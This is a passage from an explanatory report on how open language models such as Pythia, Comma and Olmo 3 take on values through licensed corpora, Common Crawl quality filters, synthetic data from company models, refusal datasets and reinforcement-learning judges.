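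One can see this restraint as respect for users, since EleutherAI provides the base model and other people add whatever values they like. Pythia's licence, Apache 2.0, has none of BLOOM's restrictions on use, and people have used this kind of freedom in ways that EleutherAI would probably not have chosen. In 2022 the YouTuber and AI researcher Yannic Kilcher trained GPT-J, an earlier EleutherAI model, on millions of posts from 4chan's extremist board /pol/. The resulting model imitated the board's racism and sexism, and Kilcher let it post there without revealing that it was a machine.

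A base model picks up positions from its training text, but someone with different training data can often change them. In Pythia's pronoun experiment, changing the text in a small part of training was enough to change a measured bias. The experiment covered only one narrow bias, but it supports the view that training text shapes a model's positions, and it shows that later training can alter what earlier training taught. Bhatia and colleagues also found that example answers can shift a model's stances early in post-training.

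The person who post-trains a model is rarely the person asking it questions, because post-training requires technical skill, computing time and thousands of example answers. A developer who declines to choose an assistant's values therefore leaves the choice to the next developer, who may take the example answers from a company's model.

EleutherAI's own case for openness is mostly about research. Biderman told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that she did not want the developers of a model "to control who can do what studies". Pythia serves that aim very well, but it gives a member of the public with unusual political or religious views almost nothing to use.

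### The Common Pile: text with permission

One component of the Pile, Books3, came from a site that shared pirated books, and copyright complaints eventually led to takedowns of the corpus. EleutherAI then joined researchers at the University of Toronto, Hugging Face, Ai2 and elsewhere to test whether they could train a good model without such text. In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) released eight terabytes of text from 30 sources. All of it was in the public domain or, as far as they could tell, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it for any purpose.

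They applied the rule strictly, excluding licences that forbid commercial use or altered versions. They rejected whole collections, including a large index of research papers, when they could not trust that the licence came from the copyright holder. They also left out text written by language models, because it is unclear whether anyone can openly license the output of a model trained on unlicensed text. The corpus is unusual among recent ones because it deliberately excludes synthetic data from companies' chatbots.

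The sources include open-access papers, US government documents, patents going back to 1782, British parliamentary debates, court decisions, wikis, computer code and American books published before 1929. The team also picked more than 2,000 YouTube channels by hand and transcribed over 470,000 hours of video with Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model.

Test scores had more influence on the mixture than in 2020. Kandpal and colleagues trained a small model on each of the larger sources, then gave more weight to sources whose models performed better. They assumed the smaller sources were good. They also removed non-English text and applied quality and toxicity filters from other projects. A source's weight thus depended mainly on how much it helped with tests of knowledge and common sense, regardless of the opinions it contained.

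Kandpal and colleagues used this mixture to train two base models with 7 billion parameters, Comma v0.1-1T on one trillion tokens and Comma v0.1-2T on two trillion. The numbers of parameters and tokens largely determine how much computing training takes, so they compared each model with others of the same size trained on the same amount of unlicensed text. The first Comma model beat models such as Meta's Llama 1 and MPT-7B on more than half the benchmarks, and was especially strong in coding and academic knowledge. The second was competitive with Llama 2, as well as with a DeepSeek model and an early Ai2 model, even though its training repeated some sources as many as 16 times.

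These competing models date from 2023 and 2024. Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, trained on 36 trillion tokens, did better than both Comma models on most tests. Using only text with permission lowered performance little at the Comma models' scale, but training on as much text as Qwen3 would require repeating the Common Pile many times or finding far more such text.

### Whose writing an open licence lets in

Copyright covers most writing automatically. A text becomes open only if the owner licenses it, the copyright expires or the law makes an exception, as it does for work by US federal employees. The Common Pile therefore contains a lot of writing by judges, civil servants, programmers, long-dead authors and scientists whose funders require open access. It contains much less by living novelists, journalists at ordinary newspapers and personal bloggers who have never thought about licences.

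Even a blogger who chose an open licence was probably left out. Kandpal and colleagues searched 52 snapshots of Common Crawl for Creative Commons notices. The search produced many false matches, so they manually checked the 1,000 domains with the most text and kept only those where everything was under such a licence. This was a reasonable way to avoid mistakes, but it favoured big, well-organised sites.

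Both Comma and smaller test models did poorly on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can predict how everyday situations continue. Kandpal and colleagues cite earlier work which found that HellaSwag scores depend heavily on text such as personal blogs, tutorials, and pages about hobbies and sports, all scarce in the Common Pile. Their benchmarks do not measure whether this gap also affects answers to moral or political questions. Those answers might have a more official tone and, because of the old books in the dataset, some old attitudes.

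Supporters of public AI want to treat writers fairly by asking permission and to represent people broadly, but these goals conflict because the writers who have given permission are an unrepresentative sample of humanity. Kandpal and colleagues acknowledge that these writers may not have had AI in mind when they gave it. A different licensing rule or language policy would produce a different sample. KL3M, a corpus that also rejects Wikipedia's type of licence, consists almost entirely of government documents, while Common Corpus is about as large as the Common Pile but has far more text in languages other than English.

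Kandpal and colleagues call for larger openly licensed collections, and EleutherAI still presents the Common Pile as its example of such a corpus. Pythia remains a standard reference. Lambert's *Open Language Models* (October 2026) lists Pythia with Ai2's OLMo, Hugging Face's SmolLM and the newer Marin project as examples of models released with their training data and code.

### What other builders took from EleutherAI

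Companies adopted the Pile quickly. Biderman and colleagues list among its users Meta's OPT, the 530-billion-parameter Megatron-Turing model from Microsoft and Nvidia, the Chinese WuDao, and Jurassic-1, from the Israeli company AI21 Labs. The Jurassic-1 paper discusses the Pile but doesn't state that the model was trained on it. Biderman and colleagues discovered that it was by getting the model to reproduce passages of its training text, and its developers then confirmed this privately. The Pile also influenced nonprofit work. Biderman and colleagues describe BLOOM's corpus, ROOTS, as "styled after the Pile", although BigScience chose very different languages.

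A few volunteers' choices about biomedical papers and Reddit votes shaped models from several large companies. This worked against pluralism between models, because builders who might have collected different text used the same text.

EleutherAI also wrote software that others use. GPT-NeoX is a program for training large models across many chips. The Evaluation Harness runs models on a common set of tests and scores them the same way, and EleutherAI calls it the standard tool for measuring open models. On a well-known multiple-choice exam, EleutherAI found that changing the scoring method to judge a model by the text of its answers instead of the letters A to D raised scores about as much as going from 6.7 to 175 billion parameters.

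A shared evaluation harness makes comparisons fairer, and any community can add its own tests. Still, builders who aim at the same tests tend to choose similar data. Kandpal and colleagues, for example, weighted their data sources by scores on such tests. The tools spread a shared idea of what makes a good model, but that idea includes very little about abortion or immigration.

EleutherAI relied on other groups' work at least as much as they relied on its work. Pythia's design largely follows GPT-3's, and Comma's follows Llama's. Kandpal and colleagues trained the Comma models with Meta's Lingua software and tested them with a system from Ai2, instead of using EleutherAI's own tools.

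## Common Crawl and quality filters: the text that most models share

OpenAI, EleutherAI and BigScience disagreed about who should build language models, but all three trained on web pages from Common Crawl. This small Californian nonprofit has saved billions of pages since 2008 and lets anyone download them for free. In *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich*, Baack (2024) checked 47 text-generating models released between 2019 and October 2023 and found that at least 30 had used a filtered version of the archive. Common Crawl supplied more than 80 per cent of the tokens for GPT-3.

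Many model builders use the same filters on Common Crawl. Because builders discard most of the archive, different filters could produce very different corpora.

### How Common Crawl chooses pages

Gil Elbaz founded Common Crawl in 2007, after several years at Google made him worry that the company could become "a monopoly of innovation". He wanted researchers and small firms to have the kind of web data that only a big search engine could collect. He chaired the organisation and was its sole funder for most of its history. It had one employee for a long time and three when Baack studied it in 2023, the year it began hiring and looking for other donors. Baack criticises it for disclosing little about its governance, which fits poorly with its image as a public resource.

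Common Crawl cannot save the whole web. In August 2023 its database held about 25 billion addresses, and each monthly crawl fetched between three and five billion pages. To choose among them, it ranks domains by harmonic centrality, a measure of how easily someone following links would arrive at a site. The score of a domain *v* is

*H(v)* = the sum, over every other domain *u*, of 1 / *d(u, v)*

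where *d(u, v)* is the smallest number of links that lead from *u* to *v*. A domain that links directly to *v* adds 1 to the score, and a domain two links away adds a half. If 1,000 domains link to a site directly and another 4,000 are two links away, they contribute 3,000 points between them. The score determines whether a domain gets into a crawl and how many of its pages do. Common Crawl then adjusts the ranking to bring in pages that it has never fetched or has not fetched for some time.

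Common Crawl ranks sites by harmonic centrality, which counts all linking sites equally, rather than by PageRank, Google's original method, which gives more weight to links from important sites. It chose harmonic centrality because it seemed better at keeping out spam. That is a sensible reason, but the choice also affects whose writing gets saved. Wikipedia is in every crawl, while a community that talks mainly on Facebook, which blocks the crawler, leaves few links for it to follow. The crawler also runs from the United States, so a site with several language versions may send it the English one.

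Common Crawl's main engineer told Baack that better coverage of languages and regions would be his first priority if he had more time and resources. Baack suggests asking communities to nominate pages, much as BigScience did for ROOTS.

A site's popularity with other sites is also a poor guide to how useful its text is for training. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, sorted pages into five groups by the PageRank of their host and trained a small model on each group. None of these models beat one trained on a mixture of all five groups.

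### From archive to corpus

*The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) gives the clearest account of how raw web pages become training text. The team, at Hugging Face, built the English corpus FineWeb from 96 Common Crawl snapshots. At each step they trained pairs of 1.7-billion-parameter models on different versions of the data and kept the version that scored better on benchmarks. As with the Common Pile, the benchmarks tested knowledge and common sense, not the balance of opinion.

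The first step is to extract the text from each web page. Common Crawl supplies files of extracted text, but they are full of menus and notices, so Penedo and colleagues went back to the original HTML and used a program that tries to keep only the main content.

Next, a small classifier estimates which language each page is in, and FineWeb keeps pages that score at least 0.65 for English. Simple rules then remove adult sites on a block list and pages with too much repetition or too little ordinary prose. At this point the corpus had about 36 trillion tokens.

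To find near-duplicates, Penedo and colleagues reduced each page to 112 numbers calculated from its five-word sequences, and divided the numbers into 14 groups of eight. Two pages count as duplicates if all eight numbers match in at least one group. For pages with similarity *s*, the probability of such a match is 1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴, or 77 per cent for pages that are 75 per cent alike and 98.8 per cent for pages that are 85 per cent alike.

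The FineWeb team first removed duplicates across all 96 snapshots. In a snapshot from 2013, a model trained on the tenth of the text that survived performed worse than one trained on the nine-tenths that had been removed, because much of the surviving text was advertising and lists of keywords. The team therefore removed duplicates only within each snapshot, which left 20 trillion tokens. As a result, a page that Common Crawl fetched repeatedly can appear in FineWeb dozens of times. Keeping one copy per web address would have removed another 71.5 per cent of the tokens. Common Crawl returns most reliably to domains that many sites link to, so its ranking probably also affects how many times a model trains on a page.

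More rules follow, some of them from C4, a corpus that Google made from a single 2019 crawl. C4 dropped every line without closing punctuation, a rule that would have cost FineWeb about 30 per cent of its tokens. Penedo and colleagues replaced it with three milder rules, which remove a page if:

- no more than 12 per cent of its lines end in punctuation
- at least 10 per cent of its characters are in repeated lines
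- at least 67 per cent of its lines are shorter than 30 characters.

A page of song lyrics or chat messages can easily break one of these. FineWeb's final size was 15 trillion tokens.

RefinedWeb, from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, stops at about this stage. The institute avoided learned quality filters because it thought they could remove too much writing by minorities. It did use a list of 4.6 million web addresses that a university in Toulouse compiled mainly to control what pupils see at school.

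### Two learned filters

FineWeb-Edu is the part of FineWeb that a classifier rated as educational. Penedo and colleagues wrote a marking scheme worth up to five points and had Meta's Llama 3 70B apply it to 460,000 pages. A page gets its first point for some basic information on an educational topic and its third for introducing "key concepts relevant to school curricula". A page with five points would be ideal for teaching children. Penedo and colleagues asked for school-level material because they did not want Llama to favour highly technical pages such as research abstracts.

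Running a 70-billion-parameter model on every page would have cost too much, so the researchers used 410,000 of the scores to train a much smaller classifier and the other 50,000 to check it. The classifier uses an existing language model to turn each page into a list of numbers, then computes a score from them. The filter keeps pages with a rounded score of 3 or more. It discarded about 91 per cent of a corpus that earlier steps had already cleaned, leaving 1.3 trillion tokens.

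Training on pages that resemble school lessons raised scores on benchmarks that resemble school exams. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects, rose from 33 to 37 per cent, and accuracy on a set of school science questions rose from 46 to 57 per cent.

Li and colleagues built their corpus, DCLM, from everything Common Crawl had saved before 2023, a pool of 240 trillion tokens. To filter it, they trained fastText, a simple and very fast text classifier, on 200,000 examples of good text and 200,000 ordinary web pages. The classifier learned which words and pairs of neighbouring words are typical of each group, so it needed no marking scheme. It then scored every page by how likely the page was to belong with the good examples, and they kept the top 10 per cent.

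Half the good examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a public collection of instructions and answers, most of which OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote. The rest were questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, each paired with its top-voted answer, which needed a score of at least five. Li and colleagues also tried using Wikipedia for the good examples. On their main set of 22 tasks, where random guessing scores 0 and perfect answers score 100, the Wikipedia version scored 35.7 and the version with instructions and Reddit answers scored 41.0.

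The final corpus has 3.8 trillion tokens, less than 2 per cent of the pool. People wrote most of these pages, but a company's chatbot helped define which ones were worth keeping. The chatbot may have had less influence than this suggests. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) reports that such filters help mainly by removing bad pages, and that the pages they keep do not particularly resemble the good examples.

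### One page, step by step

Li and colleagues compare tools for extracting text using a 1990 *New York Times* guide to American flea markets. In Common Crawl's ready-made version, menus and subscription links surround the article. The tool used for FineWeb reduces it to a list of ten markets with addresses, telephone numbers and opening days.

The list would pass FineWeb's three custom rules because well over half its lines end in a full stop, no line repeats, and only three headings are shorter than 30 characters.

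A list of flea markets with telephone numbers and opening days would almost certainly fail the educational filter. On a literal reading of the scoring scheme, it might earn one point for basic information, and the cut-off is three. A short history of flea markets that explained how traders set their prices could score much higher. DCLM's classifier would probably reject the list too, because explanatory answers rarely include telephone numbers and opening days.

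Filters like these tend to keep descriptions of a community and remove the everyday writing its members produce for each other. No one is likely to mind if a chatbot knows less about flea markets in 1990, but a mosque's prayer timetable or a union's picket notice has much the same form. Neither teaches a school subject, so both would score far lower than an encyclopedia article about Islam or strikes.

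Style alone can change whether a page passes a quality filter. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia while keeping the information the same. The average score from the FineWeb-Edu classifier rose from 1.19 to 1.49. Across that classifier and two from Nvidia, 5 to 7 per cent of pages passed only after the rewrite.

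They also asked master's students to apply the marking scheme to 100 pages, and the students' scores averaged 0.77 points lower than Llama's. These pages' scores had changed most after rewriting, so the typical gap may be smaller. Llama's scores still seem generous, and the small classifier was trained on them.

### Whose writing the filters remove

In 2022 Suchin Gururangan and colleagues applied a copy of GPT-3's quality filter to articles from American high school newspapers. The filter gave higher scores to articles from larger schools in richer, better-educated and more urban areas. In 2024 Li Lucy and colleagues tested quality filters and language identification on the "about" pages of roughly 10 million websites, where people describe who they are and where they live. They found that some quality filters selected pages largely by topic, and that language identification missed English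 pages from certain parts of the world.

FineWeb-Edu similarly favors some topics over others. Penedo and colleagues found that it has a larger share of pages on education, history, culture and politics than FineWeb, and a smaller share on business, law, entertainment and travel. They also compared models trained on the two corpora by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. The FineWeb-Edu model did better on Wikipedia's articles about Allah (10.8, against 14.1 for FineWeb) and worse on Reddit posts (29.9 against 23.8).

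The largest differences were on Twitter. For tweets in African American English, perplexity rose from 247 with FineWeb to 575 with FineWeb-Edu. For tweets in the English typical of white Americans, it rose from 99 to 192. The educational filter made the model worse at both and widened the gap between them.

Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, looked for African American Language in 12 corpora. An automatic detector labelled 0.03 per cent of FineWeb's documents as African American Language, but 0.0009 per cent of FineWeb-Edu's. Of the 16 language, toxicity and quality filters they tested, 13 were more likely to remove web pages in African American Language than pages in White Mainstream English.

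The percentages are rough because the detector makes many mistakes. When three native speakers checked samples from C4, they found features of the dialect in fewer than half the texts the detector had flagged. Many of the others were lists of search terms or rappers' names. They thought that 51 per cent of the texts with such features were probably not by native speakers. Some came from companies imitating the dialect to sell things. Loosening the filters would therefore let in a lot of imitation as well as genuine text. Deas and colleagues suggest that the choice of sources may matter more, since transcripts of natural conversation did better in most filters but are scarce online.

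These studies measured dialect, topic, style and place. They show that "quality" depends on a particular idea of good writing, one close to that of a textbook or encyclopedia. They didn't test whether the discarded pages take different positions on abortion or immigration from the ones kept, and a filter could remove most of a community's writing without changing the overall balance of opinion.

### Who uses the same corpora

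Filtering the archive is expensive. Penedo and colleagues spent about 80,000 hours of processing on top-end Nvidia chips for their experiments, and another 6,000 to run the educational classifier. Most builders save themselves the trouble and download a corpus that someone else has filtered. These are the main versions of Common Crawl behind some well-known models:

| Model | Builder | Filtered version of Common Crawl |
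|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | OpenAI's own |
| Llama 1 | Meta | C4 and one other |
| Falcon | Technology Innovation Institute | RefinedWeb |
| Pythia | EleutherAI | Pile-CC |
| BLOOM | BigScience | OSCAR |
| OLMo 2 | Ai2 | DCLM |
| Marin 8B | A Stanford-led open project | DCLM, then Nvidia's Nemotron-CC |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | FineWeb-Edu, DCLM and FineWeb-2 |
| Apertus | EPFL, ETH Zurich and the Swiss supercomputing centre | FineWeb-Edu, an educational subset of DCLM, and FineWeb-2 |

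The last four models come from a nonprofit, a university-led project, a company and a group of public institutions, yet all four use DCLM or part of it. Ai2 has since made its own mixture, Dolma 3, which also draws heavily on Common Crawl. The first premise of the case for pluralism, that different governance leads to different decisions, looks weak here. The builders mostly chose to accept a few researchers' judgement of what a good web page is.

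The method has also spread to other languages. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) describes an educational classifier built for an Arabic model and trained on 100,000 web pages. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 scored the pages from 0 to 5, as in FineWeb-Edu. So even a corpus written entirely in Arabic can depend on a Chinese company's model for its standard of quality.

### Why a shared source may matter less

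Filters can produce very different corpora from the same archive. Deas and colleagues estimate that African American Language is about 200 times as common in RedPajama-v2, a lightly filtered corpus, as in FineWeb-Edu. A community that dislikes the textbook style could start from RedPajama-v2 or the raw archive and train a classifier on its own examples of good writing. Training one with fastText takes little compute and would require thousands of examples rather than millions. Accepting lower scores on the usual benchmarks would be harder.

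FineWeb-2, a multilingual corpus by a team from Hugging Face and EPFL, extends FineWeb's method to more than 1,000 languages. It adjusts the filtering rules for each language, because a limit on word length or repetition that suits English may be wrong for Finnish or Thai. It can still include only text that Common Crawl has collected.

Shared text is also a poor explanation for why models share values, because Ceron and colleagues found similar political leanings in corpora with no documents in common. A builder who stopped using Common Crawl, or filtered it differently, might still produce a model with much the same politics.

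Without Common Crawl, there might be far fewer noncommercial models. OpenAI and Anthropic run their own crawlers, which takes money and expertise that volunteer groups and universities rarely have. Baack knows of no free alternative on a similar scale, and says the archive has allowed outsiders to build models and others to inspect their training text.

### Publishers who want to leave

That free supply is now in dispute. Common Crawl says that it obeys robots.txt, a file in which site owners tell crawlers which pages to avoid, and that it does not go behind paywalls. But in November 2025 Alex Reisner reported in *The Atlantic* that the archive held millions of paywalled articles and that Common Crawl had misled publishers about removing them. In *Setting the Record Straight* (2025), published the same day, Common Crawl denied that it had lied. PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled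 content to AI companies despite publisher objections* names OpenAI, Google and Anthropic among the companies that trained on the archive.

The disagreement is partly about principle. Common Crawl's director had told Baack that the organisation would challenge the disparity of letting people, but not machines, read a page. He thought developers should control what a model does when people use it, rather than by taking pages out of the archive.

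Publishers have become more insistent since then. *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that Digital Content Next, a trade body for large American publishers, sent a cease-and-desist letter in June 2026, demanding that Common Crawl stop collecting its members' protected articles and delete those it already had. Common Crawl keeps a public list of owners who have opted out, including the BBC, *The Guardian* and *Le Monde*. One entry, from another trade association, covers more than 900 news sites.

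Deleting old pages is slow. The marketing agency Digital Applied (2026) reports that removals for Danish publishers were only about half complete more than six months after the publishers requested them. Deletion also doesn't affect copies that model builders have already downloaded. FineWeb's snapshots go back to 2013, so if a newspaper blocks the crawler today, models released next year may still be trained on years of its articles.

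Macpherson and Tumadóttir (2026), in *Creating a New Internet Bargain to Preserve Fair Use*, warn that the most valuable writing is the most likely to disappear from the open web, while technology firms sign exclusive agreements for data. They work for Public Knowledge and Creative Commons, which campaign for an open internet, but the concern is reasonable because a large company can pay for a newspaper's archive and Ai2 or a group of volunteers usually can't. If the opt-outs succeed, noncommercial models may be trained on a narrower range of recent journalism than the companies' models.

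## OLMo: fully open models from a philanthropic institute

Ai2 is much richer than EleutherAI. A single training run of the larger Olmo 3 model cost about as much as EleutherAI's annual budget. Ai2 also post-trains its models and publishes the data and code, so outsiders can check who made each decision that turned a base model into an assistant.

### Who runs Ai2

An appointed board governs Ai2 and hires its chief executive. Its members include Jody Allen, the sister of founder Paul Allen. Paul Allen's company Vulcan funded the institute at first, then his estate did, and most of the money now comes from the Fund for Science and Technology.

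Ai2 leads a project with the National Science Foundation and researchers at four American universities. According to Ai2's *Open by design* (2026), Nvidia contributed $77 million of the project's $152 million, leaving about $75 million from the government. The project is meant to give scientists open models that they can inspect and build on, and both Ai2 and the foundation also mention US leadership in AI. Neither aim has much to do with offering the public a range of moral or political views.

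Ai2 says it trained a 32-billion-parameter version of its everyday assistant because users had been asking for one. But Ai2's staff decide which requests to grant, and nobody outside the institute votes on the training data, the models' rules for refusing requests or the next chief executive.

### Dolma 3: choosing text by test scores

Ettinger and colleagues pretrained Olmo 3 on Dolma 3, a mix of 5.9 trillion tokens. About 76 per cent comes from Common Crawl and 14 per cent from academic PDFs. Most of the rest is code and web pages about mathematics. Wikipedia and Wikibooks supply 0.04 per cent. The team removed web pages and PDFs that were not in English. Their learned quality filter resembles DCLM's, but its examples of good text include more chatbot conversations.

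To decide how much of each subject to include, they sorted the web pages into 24 topics, such as politics and software development. They trained many tiny models, each with 30 million parameters, on different proportions of these topics. Then they measured how well each model predicted the correct answers to benchmark questions, in bits per byte:

bits per byte = −log₂ *p*(answer) / number of bytes in the answer

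A model that gives a ten-letter answer a probability of 1 in 1,024 needs ten bits to encode ten bytes, so it scores 1 bit per byte. Lower scores are better. For each task, Ettinger and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts the score from the proportions, then searched for the proportions with the lowest predicted average score across tasks.

The resulting mix has a far larger share of science, mathematics and software than the web does, which leaves less room for everything else. Ai2 chose the mix to improve scores on tests that mostly cover science, medicine, mathematics, code and general knowledge, so the share of pages on religion or politics could shrink without anyone at Ai2 deciding that those subjects mattered less.

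When the team optimised for question answering, mathematics or coding separately, the method produced a different mix each time. A community could therefore influence the mix by writing its own tests. If the benchmarks included enough questions about Catholic teaching or Nigerian politics, the method would probably favour pages that help to answer them. It would select for knowledge of a view rather than agreement with it.

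Ai2 made some decisions about Dolma 3 on ethical grounds. Its crawler for the PDFs identified itself, obeyed robots.txt and did not bypass paywalls. To protect privacy, the team worked with human annotators to set rules based on which kinds of document people intend to make public, then used two of Google's Gemma models to apply them. The rules allowed a conference paper to name its authors and their employers but excluded a bank statement with the same details. This step removed about 5 per cent of the PDFs remaining at that point.

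### Mid-training: text written by companies' models

After pretraining, Ettinger and colleagues trained the model on another 100 billion tokens, chosen mainly to improve mathematics, code and question answering. Well over half of this mid-training text is synthetic. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini turned Reddit discussions of academic subjects into multiple-choice questions.

Ai2's team found that mathematics pages rewritten by Meta's Llama worked very well, but Llama's licence would have restricted what people could do with the data. Because Ai2 was committed to openness, the team had the pages rewritten again by another company's model, Alibaba's Qwen3.

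Mid-training raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average on a group of mathematics tests from 23.5 to 59.8, which shows why a nonprofit would accept the help. It also means Olmo 3's base model has been trained on a lot of text written by assistants before post-training starts. A community that wants to avoid this can start from a checkpoint saved before mid-training, but it would lose most of the gain.

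In the last part of base training, which teaches the model to handle long documents, Ai2 tried several models for writing new exercises and chose its own OLMo 2. From mid-training on, companies' models did much of the other writing and judging:

| Stage | Models that wrote or rewrote text | Models that judged or checked it |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-training | OpenAI's GPT-4.1, o4-mini and GPT-4o mini; Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Qwen3; Google's Gemini | Mostly programs and benchmark tests |
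| Example answers | Alibaba's QwQ-32B; DeepSeek R1; OpenAI's GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-5 | GPT-4.1, which wrote tests for computer code |
| Preference pairs | Qwen3 in two sizes; GPT-4o and GPT-3.5; a pool of other models | GPT-4.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | GPT-4.1, which rewrote some questions | Qwen3 32B |

### Dolci: whose answers the assistant imitates

Dolci, Ai2's collection of post-training data, builds on Tülu 3, an earlier open recipe from the institute. Ai2 used Dolci to make two kinds of assistant: Olmo 3 Think, which reasons at length before answering, and Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers directly. In a post announcing the models, Lambert describes both recipes as "distilled from a variety of leading, open and closed, language models". Distilling a model means training another one on its answers.

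Ai2 trained the 32-billion-parameter Think model on about 2.25 million example answers. Most concern mathematics, code or precise instructions, where opinions rarely come up. Values are more likely to appear in the general conversations, whose prompts came from WildChat and from OpenAssistant, a collection written by volunteers. Ai2 kept the volunteers' questions but used DeepSeek R1 to write new answers.

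Ettinger and colleagues saw that this could bring in a government's politics, and they removed examples whose reasoning contained too many Chinese characters or reflected "Chinese political values". This is the most openly political decision in the recipe, and a nonprofit's staff made it. They list no equivalent filter for American political values, although OpenAI's models also generated much of the data.

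Olmo 3 Instruct starts from the Think model's first stage of post-training, so it inherits some of DeepSeek's influence. It then trains on another 2.15 million examples, including about 302,000 with prompts from WildChat. Bhatia and colleagues found that training on WildChat's original GPT-3.5 answers made a model more neutral about immigration. Ettinger and colleagues replaced answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with new ones from GPT-4.1. That may have changed how the data affects the model's stance on immigration, but any stance in the new answers still comes from OpenAI.

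The team kept a dataset if it improved at least some benchmark scores. They chose between finished versions partly by "vibe tests", in which staff asked the models questions and compared the replies, so the staff's taste has some influence on Olmo's manner. Only 290 of the Think model's training examples are about Olmo's identity. Ai2 had not yet put much work into the assistant's personality, and the team listed "better character training" among its plans.

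### Safety data and refusals

Ai2 took a clearer position on what its assistant should refuse. About 4 per cent of the Think model's examples come from three sets of prompts that the institute had already used for Tülu 3:

- CoCoNot (9,549 prompts) covers requests that a model should not simply carry out, because they are dangerous or, for instance, because they rest on a false assumption.
- WildGuardMix (36,673) has a mixture of harmful and harmless requests.
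- WildJailbreak (40,002) includes attempts to trick a model into giving harmful answers, along with innocent requests that look similar.

Researchers at Ai2 and the University of Washington did much of the work on these sets. CoCoNot's first author, Faeze Brahman, is also a core contributor to Olmo 3. The refusal norms therefore come largely from a small group of specialists, who settled them in earlier research projects. Ai2 chose which dangers the prompts cover, but a company's model, DeepSeek R1, generated the Think model's replies to them.

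Ai2 seems to have been willing to give up some performance for safety. In a small experiment for the Instruct model, adding safety examples lowered the average benchmark score from 29.0 to 27.0 and a coding score from 23.2 to 14.0. The team still included safety data in the final mix.

The finished 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct model scored 89.5 on Ai2's safety tests, compared with 81.6 for Qwen3 32B and 68.8 for Google's Gemma 3 27B. Olmo 3 thus behaves differently from a company model that generated much of its training data, which supports the idea that a nonprofit's own decisions can change a model. A high score shows that a model's responses fit the tests' definition of harmful requests, so someone with a different definition might find Olmo too strict or too lax.

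### Preference pairs without a preference

Although developers have mostly used preference data to bring models closer to human values, Ettinger and colleagues used it mainly to improve reasoning. For each prompt, they took one answer from Qwen3 32B and another from Qwen3 0.6B, a model about a fiftieth of the size. They assumed the larger model's answer was better, so nobody had to compare the two.

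Suppose the prompt is "How many days are there from 20 March to 5 April?" The larger model counts 11 days to the end of March and five more, and answers 16. The smaller one treats March as having 30 days and answers 15. Training adjusts Olmo's parameters to raise the probability of the larger model's answer relative to the smaller model's.

The contrast between the two answers in each pair mattered more than the quality of the better one. When the team trained an early 7-billion-parameter version to imitate Qwen3 32B's answers, its average score fell from 70.3 to 64.5, whereas training it on the pairs raised the score to 72.9.

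If the prompt instead asks whether a country should admit more immigrants, both answers come from Alibaba's models, which may well take the same position. The larger model's answer will probably be clearer and better organised, so Olmo learns to write clearly. If that answer is also more cautious, Olmo may learn some of the caution too, even though no one at Ai2 chose it.

For the Instruct model, the team added pairs of answers that GPT-4.1 had judged. Their first attempt brought no gain over the older OLMo 2 data, probably because nearly all the answers were good, so they added answers from weaker models and used the worst as the one to avoid. LLM judges also tend to favour long answers, so for chat Ettinger and colleagues limited the difference in length between paired answers to 100 tokens. This lowered some mathematics scores at that stage, but staff almost always preferred the shorter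 replies, and the team put that judgement about style ahead of the benchmark.

### An Alibaba model as the judge

In reinforcement learning, Olmo writes several answers to the same prompt, and each receives a reward. For general chat, Qwen3 32B gives the reward as a score from 0 to 1, in some cases by comparing the answer with a reference. Training then uses each answer's advantage:

*A* = the answer's reward − the average reward of the group

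If four answers score 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3, the average is 0.6. Training makes the first answer more likely and the last one less likely, and the two in the middle have no effect.

General chat makes up about a fifth of the Think model's prompts at this stage and 29 per cent of the Instruct model's. Some of these prompts come from a newer version of WildChat, in which users debate politics. When such a prompt has no reference answer, the scores from Alibaba's model determine which of Olmo's replies training strengthens.

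Ettinger and colleagues also dropped a common penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point. Bhatia and colleagues had found that an older algorithm with such a penalty barely changed a model's stance on immigration, so without the penalty, the judge's preferences may affect Olmo 3 more.

OLMo's norms can shift even when its developers aren't trying to change them. After the first release, Ai2 continued the Think model's reinforcement learning for 21 days to improve its reasoning. Its safety score rose from 68.8 to 83.6, although the data for this stage had no separate safety category. Some of the chat prompts came from Tülu 3 and may have included safety questions, or the judge may have rewarded careful answers.

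### What full openness adds

Outsiders can see how Olmo 3 drew on work from OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek because Ai2 published this information. Ai2 also offers a tool, OlmoTrace, that searches the training data for exact matches to passages in a model's answer and displays the documents that contain them. If Olmo calls a tax "a burden on working families", a user can look for web pages or example answers with the same phrase. A match does not prove that those documents caused the answer, and the tool may find no match when Olmo states a position in new words.

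Researchers can learn more by counting what is in the corpus. Yuan He, then at the University of Oxford, and his co-authors studied why models recognise a fact in one form but not in a logically equivalent one. They traced the asymmetry to how often the people or things in the fact appear in the pretraining text. Yuan He told Ai2 that Olmo "uniquely enabled" this work because it is fully open. The team could have observed the asymmetry in a closed model, but could not have counted the names in its training text. Ceron and colleagues needed similar access to compare the political stances in training corpora with those in models' answers.

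Ai2 reports that other outsiders have used its data and models to find unintended behaviours and gaps in medical knowledge. They can also study how a behaviour develops, since even the previous generation, described in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), came with thousands of checkpoints. Google has repeated the training run for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on its own chips, a demanding test of whether the published recipe works.

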